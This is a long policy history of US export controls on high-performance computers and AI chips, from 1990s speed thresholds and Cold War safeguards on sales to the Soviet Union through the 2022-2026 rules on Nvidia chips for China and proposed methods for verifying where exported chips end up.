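A chip has the same TPP whether a buyer orders one or 100,000, so TPP does not show how much computing power a country can assemble. Small processors have posed this problem since the early 1990s. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), noted that manufacturers were making some microprocessors in volumes of 100,000 or more, and that tens or hundreds of them would fit in a suitcase.

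According to the same paper, a collection of processors does not necessarily amount to a supercomputer. Intel had spent millions of dollars on software to coordinate its parallel machines, and without it the hardware was "all but useless". Transputers, British processors designed to work in groups, were harder to control because they came with standard software and a user could combine several hundred of them without much trouble. Two clusters with the same peak speed could therefore differ greatly in what they could do, depending on the software the buyer could get.

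Good programmers can also compensate for slow hardware. The Russian authors, one of whom headed computational mathematics at the nuclear weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, thought their country had done this very successfully for high-priority applications. They were judging their own side's work, and little about it had appeared in the West. But even partial success would mean that Soviet weapons designers got more from their computers than a comparison of peak speeds implied.

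Software gains have the same effect in AI. *Rosetta Stone* estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Some of these gains come from using shorter numbers, which does not change a chip's TPP. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and its TPP is 15,832 in both cases. A developer who learns to train a model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can therefore get up to twice as many operations from the same chip.

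## Where the line is drawn, and products built to stay under it

Once officials can measure a computer's speed, they have to decide how fast it can be before exporting it requires a licence. If the threshold is too low, companies need licences for machines that any dealer sells, and if it is too high, a weapons laboratory can buy what it needs without a licence.

### Two bounds

In the mid-1990s, the US government got a method for choosing the number from a Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics* by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). The method compares two levels of performance. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers that are too common, or too easy to get, for a government to control. The upper bound is the lowest speed at which a computer can do some important military job. A threshold makes sense only between them:

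lower bound ≤ threshold ≤ upper bound

A licensing threshold set below the lower bound costs sellers money without stopping any buyer, while one set above the upper bound lets through machines that are fast enough for the job. If the lower bound rises above the upper bound, no threshold can keep buyers from getting such machines.

The lower bound depends on more than speed. Johnston explains that the supercomputers of the early 1980s were easy to control because they were large, few in number and useless without long-term help from the manufacturer. None of this is true of a server that dealers keep in stock and owners can expand by adding processors.

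Foreign availability can also raise the lower bound, but it is a separate problem from large numbers. A computer can be impossible to control even if only American companies make it, because they have sold too many to track. And a foreign product may exist in such small numbers that a US control still works. Since 1979, the test in American law has therefore been whether foreign goods are available in sufficient quantity and are comparable in quality.

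According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Stanford study concluded that controls on computers below 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective. The study also found important national security work being done on computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 MTOPS and above.

That left little room, because the work at 7,000 MTOPS was already at the lower bound, which was rising with every new generation of processors. If the bound doubled every 18 months, it would pass 10,000 MTOPS in about nine months. The speed a given military program needs does not rise this way, and better software can reduce it. Any fixed threshold of this kind eventually becomes obsolete, although designers keep finding new work for faster machines.

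GAO reviewed the study in 1998 and found two weaknesses. The study gave little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and it had not assessed whether the countries of concern could use them for military work, although the government had asked for that assessment. Its principal author said the government lacked enough data for one. The upper bound therefore came from what American laboratories did with their computers, and Russian or Chinese scientists might have needed more or less computing power for the same job.

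Three years later, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) applied the method again and examined whether any range of thresholds still satisfied its premises. The U.S. Department of Commerce released the study as part of the periodic reviews President Clinton had ordered in 1993.

### The line in the 1990s

The limit had been changing for two decades by then. Nixon raised it fourfold in 1974. In 1988, Congress set a supercomputer threshold of 160 million floating-point operations per second. According to Johnston, the Commerce Department replaced that threshold in 1990 with three levels, of 100, 150 and 300 million, and applied them according to how risky it considered the country.

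The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concluded that advances in ordinary computers had made fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete, and proposed indexing them instead. The government kept setting fixed thresholds. An agreement with Japan, the only other major manufacturer, put the supercomputer line at 195 MTOPS. In May 1991, CoCom decided that the best computers available outside its membership reached 26 MTOPS, far below that line.

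By 1993 American workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, had reached the 195 MTOPS line. Sun Microsystems complained that it was losing customers to Taiwanese and Korean companies outside CoCom. That autumn Clinton announced he would raise the line to 2,000 MTOPS, but after talks with Japan, the level that took effect in February 1994 was 1,500.

*Building on the Basics* became much of the basis for the larger change that Clinton announced in October 1995, a month before the study's publication. The new rules, in force from January 1996, divided the world into four tiers:

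| Tier | Examples | What companies could sell without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Any computer |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, most of Latin America | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost nothing |

The limits of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS match the levels in the study. The lower limit for military users in tier 3 came from a different idea, that a machine too common to keep out of Russia might still be worth withholding from a Russian weapons designer, if only to make the designer look for another seller. Companies selling computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS now had to work out whether the customer was civilian before deciding whether they needed a licence.

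### Sales to the weapons laboratories

That arrangement failed within its first year. In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his country's nuclear weapons laboratories had bought American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics had sold four machines to Chelyabinsk-70 in 1996 and said it had understood they were for modelling pollution. IBM computers had reached the other main laboratory, Arzamas-16, through a dealer. The United States had licensed none of these sales.

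The timing made matters worse because Russia had just signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, so its weapons designers would depend more on simulation. Mikhailov presented the computers as a way to maintain the arsenal without testing. IBM's subsidiary for the region pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003.

Reports of sales to China followed. A Sun computer had gone through a Hong Kong dealer to a military-linked institute in Changsha, and Sun later got it back. Silicon Graphics had sold a machine to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which critics of the policy connected with missile research.

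Johnston describes how supporters of tighter controls used these cases to regain the initiative. Companies had previously decided on their own whether a buyer counted as a civilian. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which Congress passed in November 1997, required them to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the arms control agency then had ten days to object. If any of them did, the company had to apply for a licence.

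Congress also made the notice level harder to raise. A president who wanted to raise it had to send Congress a justification and wait 180 days. Between 1995 and 2002 the civilian limit for tier 3 doubled about every 16 months, and at that pace computers became roughly 30 per cent faster during each wait.

A House select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, then investigated technology transfers to China. The declassified version of the Cox report, published in May 1999, warned that American computers could help China with nuclear weapons, missiles, code-breaking and command of its forces, and noted that the United States had gradually relaxed its controls. Much of the warning concerned potential uses, because the US government had very little information on how China was using the machines.

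The report did not stop the line from rising. Clinton announced another increase on 1 July 1999, five weeks after its release, and four more followed:

| Announced | Civilian users in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military users in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
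| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The notice level lagged behind because of the waiting period. In the autumn of 1999 it was still 2,000 MTOPS, and a new Apple desktop, the Power Mac G4, exceeded it. Apple based an advertising campaign on the restriction. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000.

The separate limit for military users disappeared that August. It had depended on companies and officials being able to track individual machines, which was no longer feasible once the machines were ordinary office servers. By January 2002 the remaining limit was 27 times as high as in 1995. The Bush administration continued Clinton's policy of raising it, so the change owed more to the computer market than to Clinton's enthusiasm for trade.

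### Chips made to measure

The October 2022 rule on AI chips, by contrast, set its threshold close to the performance of a chip already on sale, Nvidia's A100. Exporters needed a licence for a chip if it reached 4,800 on the early version of total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

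Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers a month later. It had the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the company sold the H800, a version of its newer H100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The H800 did 16-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as the A100, whose sale the rule had been written to stop.

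In October 2023 BIS replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density. For data centre chips going to China, the revised rule had two levels:

- **Licence:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Notice:** a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The exporter could ship unless BIS objected within 25 days.

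Like the 1998 act's procedure for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, the 2023 notice band let officials examine a shipment without making the company apply for a full licence. But the 1998 procedure gave several departments a chance to catch a bad customer, while the notice band mainly let BIS see shipments of chips just below the limit.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below both levels. Its TPP of 2,368 was 1.3 per cent under the notice limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was under 3.2. To make it, Nvidia took the large piece of silicon from its H100, disabled most of its arithmetic capacity and added faster memory. Nvidia similarly made a reduced version of its RTX 4090 gaming graphics card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700 instead of about 5,300.

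Designing chips to stay under the limit was legal and unsurprising. Companies can see from a published limit exactly what they may sell, and chip designers can adjust a product much more finely than legislators can adjust a rule. Designers therefore reduce whatever the rule measures and keep the rest. In 2022 the least damaging cut was to the speed of links between chips, and in 2023 it was to arithmetic speed. Both times, the reduced chip kept the features that mattered most for some valuable kind of AI work.

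In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence, without changing the published limits. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the rules, and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and commitments. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed itself three months later and assured Nvidia that sales could resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

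The government can act by letter within days, which helps when a rule doesn't cover a new product. But the H20 episode made the published threshold less useful to exporters, who could no longer tell from it whether a sale would go ahead.

### The opening to the H200

The government drew the line to fit the H200. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the chip, and in January 2026 BIS set the limits for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both, at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's competing MI325X only just fits, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

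To get a licence for a chip within those limits, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and American customers will not face delays because of the Chinese order.
- Production for China does not take factory capacity away from more advanced chips for American customers.
- Shipments of the chip to China amount to no more than half of what the company has sold of it in the United States.
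- The buyer screens its own customers and does not serve the Chinese military.
- An independent American laboratory tests the chips before they go.

The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect its 25 per cent as a tariff, according to Technopolis News. The most unusual condition limits sales to China to half the American volume. This restricts the total computing power China can buy, which a per-chip threshold does not, but the limit rises whenever American customers buy more.

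Licences came slowly at first. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress of "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Case-by-case review gives officials discretion, which a superior who wants the sales can also use.

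James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing was also limiting imports, so a US licence did not guarantee a sale.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures match the TPP of Nvidia's B300, about 56,000, divided by that of the H20 and the H200 respectively. "Uncontrolled" is too strong a word for a chip that still needs a licence. The B300's high TPP also comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running a finished model better than training one. At 16 bits, the B300 is about 15 times as fast as the H20 and 2.3 times as fast as the H200, so the change still removes most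 of the gap.

### What a company may sell to China in December 2026

The answer depends on the chip:

- **Blackwell and newer chips:** Officials refuse licences, including for Nvidia's still newer Rubin chips.
- **The H200 and chips up to the January 2026 limits:** BIS may grant a licence case by case. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 in November 2026 for its own reasons, but the rule remains in force.
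- **The H20:** Nvidia needs a licence under the April 2025 decision, and the government has been willing to grant one since that summer.
- **Chips below the 2023 limits:** Exporters generally need no licence unless the buyer is on the Entity List or plans a prohibited use, such as a military one.

These limits apply to chips that enter China. Since November 2026 a separate rule has restricted sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely.

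### Fixing the line by law

The administration could change any of these limits at any time, and members of Congress have tried to restrict that freedom. A bipartisan group of senators led by Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 decision. It would order the Commerce Department to refuse licences to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for 30 months for any chip more advanced than those the United States then allowed. This would have blocked licences for the H200. After that period, Commerce could loosen the rules but would have to brief Congress first.

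The first House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have given Congress 30 days to review a proposed export of advanced chips and block it by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Congress has a similar procedure for foreign arms sales. The president can veto such a resolution, so in practice Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wanted.

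Later versions focused on where to draw the line. An amendment that Mast filed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 defined the covered chips by TPP and performance density. It excluded central processors and any chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This exempts gaming cards but makes a manufacturer's marketing part of the legal test.

By December 2026 the act was part of the annual defence bill. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) carries a summary from the act's Senate sponsor, Jim Banks. The act would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. Before less advanced chips could be exported, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break the controls on users or help unauthorised parties get remote access. Commerce could not issue blanket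 approvals. The summary does not mention a power for Congress to block individual sales.

| | SAFE CHIPS Act | AI OVERWATCH Act, December 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it bans for China | Anything above the level allowed in late 2025 | Blackwell-class chips and better |
| Length of the ban | 30 months | At least 18 months |
| H200 | Banned | Open to licensing, after certification |
| Status | Not among the export bills in the defence package | In the House's final text |

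Banks says his bill would write Trump's own policy into law, and the two do match. The bill would stop a president from trading away Blackwell chips at a summit but would leave the H200 decision in place. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supported the Senate version partly on the grounds that American companies should not have to wait for chips behind customers in hostile countries.

*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, and the January 2026 rule adopted much of that idea. This time, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell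 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed.

### A fixed line, a moving line or a lag

The two-bounds method is harder to apply to AI chips than to the computers of 1995. A weapons designer needed one machine of a certain speed, and a slower one might not finish the calculation in a useful time. An AI developer combines thousands of chips and can make up for slow ones by buying more. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H200s could carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month, while the same number of H20s would need six and a half months. No single chip speed determines whether a developer can train a powerful model, so the upper bound has to be a quantity of computing power.

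Quantity matters for the lower bound as well. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, two and a half times the 2022 limit. Judged by speed alone, foreign availability would already have made that limit ineffective. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Chinese companies want, so American sales would still add a great deal to their supply.

If the line stays fixed while American chips improve, the gap between those chips and the ones restricted buyers can get widens each year. At the rate of progress in 16-bit speed that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, that gap would grow about 11-fold in five years. This suits Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. But the line becomes pointless once China can make comparable chips in large numbers, or once mass-market gaming cards reach the same performance. Congress learned in 1999 that a threshold set by statute can stay in force after it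 has stopped making sense.

In the 1990s, the US government raised the performance threshold for export controls as it lost the ability to control more powerful computers. This kept the burden on companies low and avoided pointless licences, but it gave a rival access to nearly every computer that became widely available. The approach suits a government that wants to block only what it can realistically block, and it doesn't guarantee a lead of any particular size.

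Under a lag policy, the United States sells the chip that was the best some years ago. At Nvidia's rate of progress, a three-year lag leaves the buyer's chips about a quarter as fast as the newest ones, however long the policy lasts. A buyer with enough money and electricity can close that gap by buying four times as many chips, so a lag preserves a lead only if officials also limit the number sold.

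American policy has been drifting towards keeping the chips sold to China some time behind the newest ones, without adopting such a lag as a rule. Under the 2022 limit, a well-connected chip needed a licence if its performance reached 4,800. Under the 2026 limit, officials will not normally consider granting a licence for a chip above 21,000. By those two numbers, the ceiling on chips for China rose 4.4 times in a little over three years, doubling about every year and a half, which is close to the pace of Nvidia's own chips.

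If the goal is the largest possible lead, a fixed line with an expiry date works best, because it keeps the buyer from getting faster chips while forcing officials to check whether the control still works. The AI OVERWATCH Act has an expiry date, but it fixes the line one generation higher than SAFE CHIPS would. When the Act's 18 months run out, American chips will probably be about twice as fast, and Blackwell will be as far behind the best of them as the H200 was when Trump decided to allow its sale.

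## Selling with conditions and refusing particular users

A limit on computer speed treats every buyer in a country the same way. During détente, the United States also sold the Soviet Union computers above the limit, under conditions that officials called safeguards, which were meant to ensure the computers were used only for their declared purpose. In recent decades, the United States has more often refused sales to particular organisations, such as military institutes and supercomputing centres, while allowing sales to other buyers in the same country.

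### Serpukhov

American and British officials worked out the first safeguards for the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, which had run the world's largest proton accelerator since 1967. The historian Mario Daniels describes the case in *Einblicke / Insights* (Bellotti, Daniels and Shin, 2024). The Soviets most wanted Control Data's CDC 6600, which was about five times as fast as the 1906A from International Computers Limited (ICL), Britain's largest computer maker.

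In November 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission sent the White House a first list of conditions that might keep such a machine on physics and away from calculations for nuclear tests. Officials could not agree whether the conditions would work, and in the summer of 1970 they refused Control Data a licence.

ICL still hoped to sell the institute two 1906As. In October a British minister told Parliament that the government was talking to its allies about easing computer sales to communist countries, "subject to the provision of adequate safeguards as to their use" (Hansard, 1970). The United States vetoed the ICL sale in CoCom the next month.

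The British prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the case with Nixon in December, and Nixon agreed to reopen it. Word of the American terms got out, and in March members of Parliament asked Heath whether Nixon wanted Britain to insist on on-site inspection rights (Hansard, 1971). Heath declined to give details.

The State Department favoured a sale with safeguards, and the Defense Department opposed any sale. A panel of experts convened by the White House science office judged the risk of misuse low but not zero. It thought that secretly diverting less than about 25 per cent of the computers' capacity, for two years or more, would not be worth the effort. If the Soviets diverted that much, foreign scientists working at the institute would probably notice.

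Nixon approved the sale in May 1971 on condition that Britain put the safeguards into effect. Heath announced in July that the Americans had withdrawn their objection to the deal, which Hansard (1971) values at over £5 million.

The Soviet government accepted the inspections without protest, even though it refused to let international nuclear inspectors into the country until 1986. Daniels attributes the difference to the fact that the Soviet Union badly wanted Western computers and could not build equally good ones.

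### The terms of NSDM 247

Nixon turned the Serpukhov terms into general policy in March 1974 with National Security Decision Memorandum 247, the secret order that also raised the cap on computer speed to 32 million bits per second. Its attachment, also secret, set conditions even for machines below the new cap. CoCom would approve such a sale automatically after 28 days if the buyer signed a statement promising peaceful use, access to the computer and a report of any significant change. The seller had to visit every month, or every quarter for slower models, to check that the computer was still in place and doing the approved work.

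Officials developed further tools as they dealt with individual sales, and used them mostly on the largest machines:

- The operators had to record every computation to a fraction of a second. The company regularly passed the records to the US embassy for intelligence analysts to study.
- If a computer was more powerful than its declared job required, the manufacturer had to scale it down.
- The contract limited the spare parts that the buyer could keep on site, usually to a few months' supply, for as long as ten years.
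- In exceptional cases, the company's own engineers stayed with the computer for years.

Rationing spare parts gave the seller leverage over the buyer. An inspector could only report a violation, but a company could eventually disable a computer by withholding parts, because large computers of the time broke down often.

The seller paid for these safeguards. ICL spent between £60,000 and £80,000 a year on those at Serpukhov, including the engineers on site, which was at most about 1.6 per cent of the sale price. In CoCom, the West German delegate calculated that five years of monthly visits to a computer worth 4 million marks would cost 180,000 marks, or 4.5 per cent of its price. The British delegate said that ten years of quarterly visits at £1,500 each would, with inflation, cost more than the profit on a sale.

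The Americans replied that safeguards were "not a cost issue but a security issue" and that their allies were exaggerating. IBM did not like asking its employees in the Soviet Union "to engage in surveillance", but the government refused to reduce the reporting it required.

### The truck plant, the airline and the travel agency

Three Soviet applications tested the policy in its first two years, and a fourth ended it:

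| Buyer | Computer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kama River truck plant | One IBM 370/158 | Approved with safeguards, 1975 |
| Aeroflot | Two Sperry Univac 1106 IIs | Approved with safeguards, 1975 |
| Intourist, first request | Two IBM 370/158s | Refused, September 1975 |
| Intourist, second request | One IBM 370/145 | Approved with safeguards, September 1976 |
| Hydrometeorological Center | One Control Data Cyber 76 | Refused, June 1977 |

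The Kama plant was the largest construction project of the Soviet five-year plan, and the government meant it to be the biggest truck factory in the world. Its computer had a processing data rate (PDR) of 44 million bits per second, well above the cap. The Americans said in December 1974 that they would license the computer if there were enough safeguards, and IBM accepted their terms in March 1975.

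Those terms became the model for Aeroflot's. The manufacturer's engineers would live at the site for three years. Western representatives could enter the computer room at any time, monthly inspections would continue indefinitely, and the manufacturer would report each month on how the buyer had used its computer time.

Intourist wanted computers for taking bookings, as Aeroflot did, but its two IBM machines had a combined PDR of 88 million and several times more disc storage than any system the Americans had approved. In October 1974 the Export Administration Review Board asked for a study of whether safeguards could work on such large systems, according to the Department of Defense's *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975). The board concluded that Intourist's system "could not be adequately safeguarded against unauthorized use". Intourist would have had far more computing power than it needed,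 so it could have let others use some of it without disrupting its bookings.

IBM and Intourist settled on one smaller computer, a 370/145. Daniels gives its PDR as 24.5 million, while the government study that Ellsworth sent to the Commerce Secretary in 1975 gives 14.8 million for the model. Both figures were below the cap, but officials treated the computer as a large system because it came with so much disc storage. IBM had to control the spare parts and take back every major assembly it replaced. IBM staff had to stay for at least three years, and longer if less than 75 per cent of the computer's use was for its declared purpose by then.

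That figure matches the Serpukhov panel's estimate that the United States could tolerate the diversion of up to about a quarter of a computer's capacity.

### From a quarter of the machine to a tenth of a second

American officials gave up that tolerance when the Soviet weather service asked for a Cyber 76. Control Data offered to station two employees in Moscow, who alone would hold the operating software's source code, and to monitor the computer live from a terminal in the United States. In June 1976 a panel of 26 government experts, led by the National Bureau of Standards, found that no technically workable or affordable safeguards existed for the machine. The panel feared that Soviet users could complete a strategically important calculation by running secret jobs of only 100 milliseconds each, which nobody would detect.

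Control Data called the argument "specious". It said the Soviets would have to run 12,000 secret jobs a day to gain ten hours of computing a month in pieces of 100 milliseconds, and the usage records would show this. The company also said that nuclear work for the US government had taken the equivalent of 450 hours on a Cyber 76. At ten hours a month, such a calculation would take almost four years.

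Daniels connects the stricter standard with the decline of détente. The politics surely mattered, but so did the size of the machine. Each ICL computer at Serpukhov had a PDR of 44 million bits per second. A quarter of that was 11 million, a little less than one of the Soviet Union's own BESM-6 computers could provide. The Cyber 76 had a PDR of 723.5 million, and a quarter of that equalled about 14 BESM-6s, so a rule that had been fairly safe for the ICL machines would have been reckless for this one. Still, the panel could have set a much lower percentage instead of demanding certainty about every tenth of a second.

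The Pentagon task force that influenced the 1979 export act had broader objections. It pointed out that the companies selling the computers were also responsible for reporting violations, and could lose a customer by doing so. Their employees had no diplomatic protection if they made accusations on Soviet soil. Using a large computer also gave the buyer's programmers and technicians skills that a contract could not take back.

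Neither the task force nor Control Data knew of any case in which the Soviets had broken a safeguards agreement. This is some evidence against large, regular diversions, because resident engineers and monthly records would probably have exposed them. It is little evidence against small ones, and the people looking for violations worked for the seller.

### What China would accept

The Soviet Union let Western engineers live beside its computers, but China refused on-site inspections. American officials were still willing to compromise with China, as they did in 1976 when they approved a Cyber 172 computer for Chinese oil exploration.

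The French subsidiary of Control Data and a French geophysics firm had won the $6.7 million contract in 1974. The Chinese importer would not formally say who would use the computer or what for. According to Gong, the State Department agreed to waive the "more rigorous procedures" it required of the Soviet Union and to accept a letter containing most of the information.

In March 1976 the Commerce Department set harsher conditions than Control Data had expected, including a limit, lasting at least three years, on how China could use the computer. The company did not think China would agree, so it proposed a technical service contract instead. One technician would work at the site for 18 months and might return later. China accepted in principle, but without giving the technician unrestricted access to the computer.

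The technician could therefore see less than the engineers at Kama, and for half as long. American officials could defend the weaker terms because the computer would do only one job. They also had a political reason. They approved the sale in October, the month after Mao Zedong died, and senior officials described it as "a gesture of support to the new Chinese leadership".

### Checking where AI chips are

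Several current proposals would have the United States or its companies check on AI chips after export, mainly to find out whether chips sold to other countries have ended up in China. The engineers at Kama, by contrast, watched a computer known to be in the Soviet Union. In the 1970s a company could station an engineer with each large computer, but it cannot do that for millions of chips.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a signal from the chip, a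 statement by the company or an inspection of the data centre.

The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's case for the bill, presents this flexibility as an advantage because inspections could cover data centres that have no internet connection. But the bill describes the inspections only as "periodic". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, sensibly points out that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

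The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. By 9 December the annual defence bill included language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

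The most detailed guide to the options is by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from September on what the government could put in place within about a year. Each of their methods can catch some violations and miss others:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping papers | Direct sales to a forbidden customer | Forged papers and later resales |
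| Visiting the data centre | Missing chips | Convincing replicas |
| Live video of the data centre | Missing racks or wrong serial numbers | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Asking for a random chip back | A chip the owner cannot hand over within a day or two | A different chip with a copied serial number |
| Timing a chip's replies | A working chip too far from its approved site | Chips in transit or in storage |
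| Checking the buyer's ownership | Recorded links to a listed organisation | Well-hidden owners, and anything after the sale |
| Comparing orders with the buyer's business | An order that makes no sense for the company | A front company with a plausible business |
| Auditing cloud providers | How much computing each customer used | Customers who split their work among providers |

In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to show inspectors dummy servers with copied labels in place of machines that had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors read the equipment's serial numbers and also test whether it works.

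Asking owners to return chips would avoid the cost of sending inspectors. An owner would have to ship the chip with a given serial number to a nearby American embassy or trade office, usually within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips. Operators of one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, so a modest number of requests would add little work.

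Timing a chip's replies relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a secret key that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, because the message had to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

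Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away, which hides its true location but does not make it appear to be at an approved site. Making it seem closer is harder but possible. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, and someone with a faster private line can fool a system that allows for the usual delays. An attacker could also take over one of the servers that do the timing.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even the highest figure is about half a per cent of what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China in one quarter of 2026. Nvidia is developing such software, initially for its Blackwell chips. Chip companies would have less reason than ICL had to complain about the cost of safeguards.

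None of the location checks shows who is using the chip or for what purpose. A chip can stay at its approved site in Malaysia while a customer in China uses it over the internet.

Auditing cloud providers would come closer to the usage records of the 1970s. For each customer, the provider would calculate

total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

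A customer that runs 1,000 H200s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An auditor could compare that total with a legal limit, but could not tell from it whether the customer had trained a translation program or a tool for military intelligence.

Engineers have proposed having the chip itself keep the record. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations. Nvidia built them for finding faults, though, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software can also tell AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against users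 who disguise their work.

### Refusing military users

If the government cannot monitor a computer after the sale, it can still try to stop certain buyers from getting one. In 2007 BIS began requiring licences to export certain otherwise unrestricted goods to China if the exporter knew they were for military use. It extended the rule to Russia in 2014.

At first the rule for China depended only on what the buyer would do with the goods, so the Chinese military could still import them for other purposes. In June 2020 BIS extended the rule to military users, whatever their purpose. Military users include the armed forces, the national police and intelligence agencies. They also include anyone whose "actions or functions" are intended to support military uses, which can mean a private company or a university.

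BIS published a list of military users in December 2020, with 58 Chinese and 45 Russian names. It warned exporters that the list was incomplete. A company selling to an unlisted Chinese firm still has to find out whether that firm supports the military.

When BIS widened the rule in 2020, it also abolished an exception that had let companies send some controlled goods to civilian buyers in China, Russia and certain other countries without a licence. It reasoned that those countries were combining civilian and military development so closely that an exporter could not easily tell which it was supplying.

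### The supercomputer makers

BIS has used the Entity List against Chinese supercomputing since 2015, when it cut off the supply of Intel's chips. In June 2019 it added Sugon, one of China's main supercomputer manufacturers, along with a computing institute owned by the Chinese military and three related chip companies. BIS said Sugon had publicly acknowledged that its computers had military uses and users. Sugon also sold ordinary servers to civilian customers, but the listing covered every item subject to US export rules, and BIS would deny license applications by default.

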